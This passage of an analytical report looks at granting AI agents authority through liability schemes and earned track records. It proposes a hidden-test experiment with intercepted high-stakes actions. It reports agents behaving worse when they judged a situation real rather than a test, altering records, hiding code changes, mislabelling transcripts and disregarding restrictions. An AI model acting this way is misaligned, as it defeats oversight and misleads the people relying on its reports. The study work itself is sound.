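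The scheme resembles a performance bond more than ordinary insurance, because it doesn't pool risk across many providers. Its fixed payout may also be far smaller than the loss, but the scheme could still improve on current contracts. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that limit, a company that pays $500 a month and loses a $200,000 order could recover at most $6,000.

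The verifier can check whether an agent paid an unapproved supplier, but not whether it chose a sensible bearing. This insurance therefore mostly covers breaches of rules that a permission system could have enforced beforehand. It is most useful to customers who have to rely on a provider's controls but can't inspect them.

### Authority earned by record

A company could also give an agent little authority at first and expand it as the agent builds a good record, but the record has to be long to show that serious failures are rare. If an agent has completed *n* tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 faultless orders, the spare-parts agent could still fail on up to 1% of future orders.

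If a failure loses the full value of an order, a 1% failure rate costs up to $20 an order on average under a $2,000 limit. If the company raises the limit to $20,000 on the same record, that figure rises to $200. The record needed grows in proportion to the limit, so bringing the figure back to $20 would take 3,000 faultless orders, ten times as many as before. An agent that places ten orders a month would need 25 years to complete them. The company can pool the records of many copies of the same agent, but a new model or new instructions may make the old record a poor guide.

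This calculation also assumes that the agent treats a $20,000 order like a $2,000 one. Critics of earned authority doubt that good conduct at low stakes predicts good conduct at high stakes, because a powerful agent faces situations and temptations that a restricted one never meets. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude had to judge whether it was in a test before it acted, and it misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. Case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript in simulated high-stakes settings. And if an agent behaves well because it expects more authority later, as in Tian's model, its good record is weaker evidence of how it will use that authority.

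Defenders can answer that most known failures weren't strategic. The agents in Anthropic's October cases were trying to finish their tasks, and they disregarded restrictions even when little was at stake, so failures like these would show up in a record of low-stakes work. A company can also raise limits in small steps, so that each new level is close to one the agent has already handled, and lower them again after a failure. This reply is persuasive for actions the company can reverse, but much weaker for a deletion or a large payment, where even the first failure may do lasting harm. The company should keep those actions under separate control however good the agent's record is.

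Researchers could get better data on how far an agent's track record can be trusted by randomly giving more authority to half of the agents that had qualified for it. A gateway would intercept each high-stakes action before it took effect and return a realistic response, so that failures did no harm and the agents had little reason to suspect a test. To detect a rise in violations from 1 in 1,000 actions to 3 in 1,000, they would need about 8,000 actions in each group, or more if copies of one model tend to fail together.

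Researchers would have to repeat this with perhaps 20 models, mainly to see whether those with the cleanest low-stakes records also committed the fewest violations at high stakes. They would analyse separately any runs in which an agent said it was being tested. If violation rates at low and high stakes were closely correlated, companies could let agents earn most of their authority through their low-stakes records. If not, companies would have to set each permission by the worst damage it could allow.
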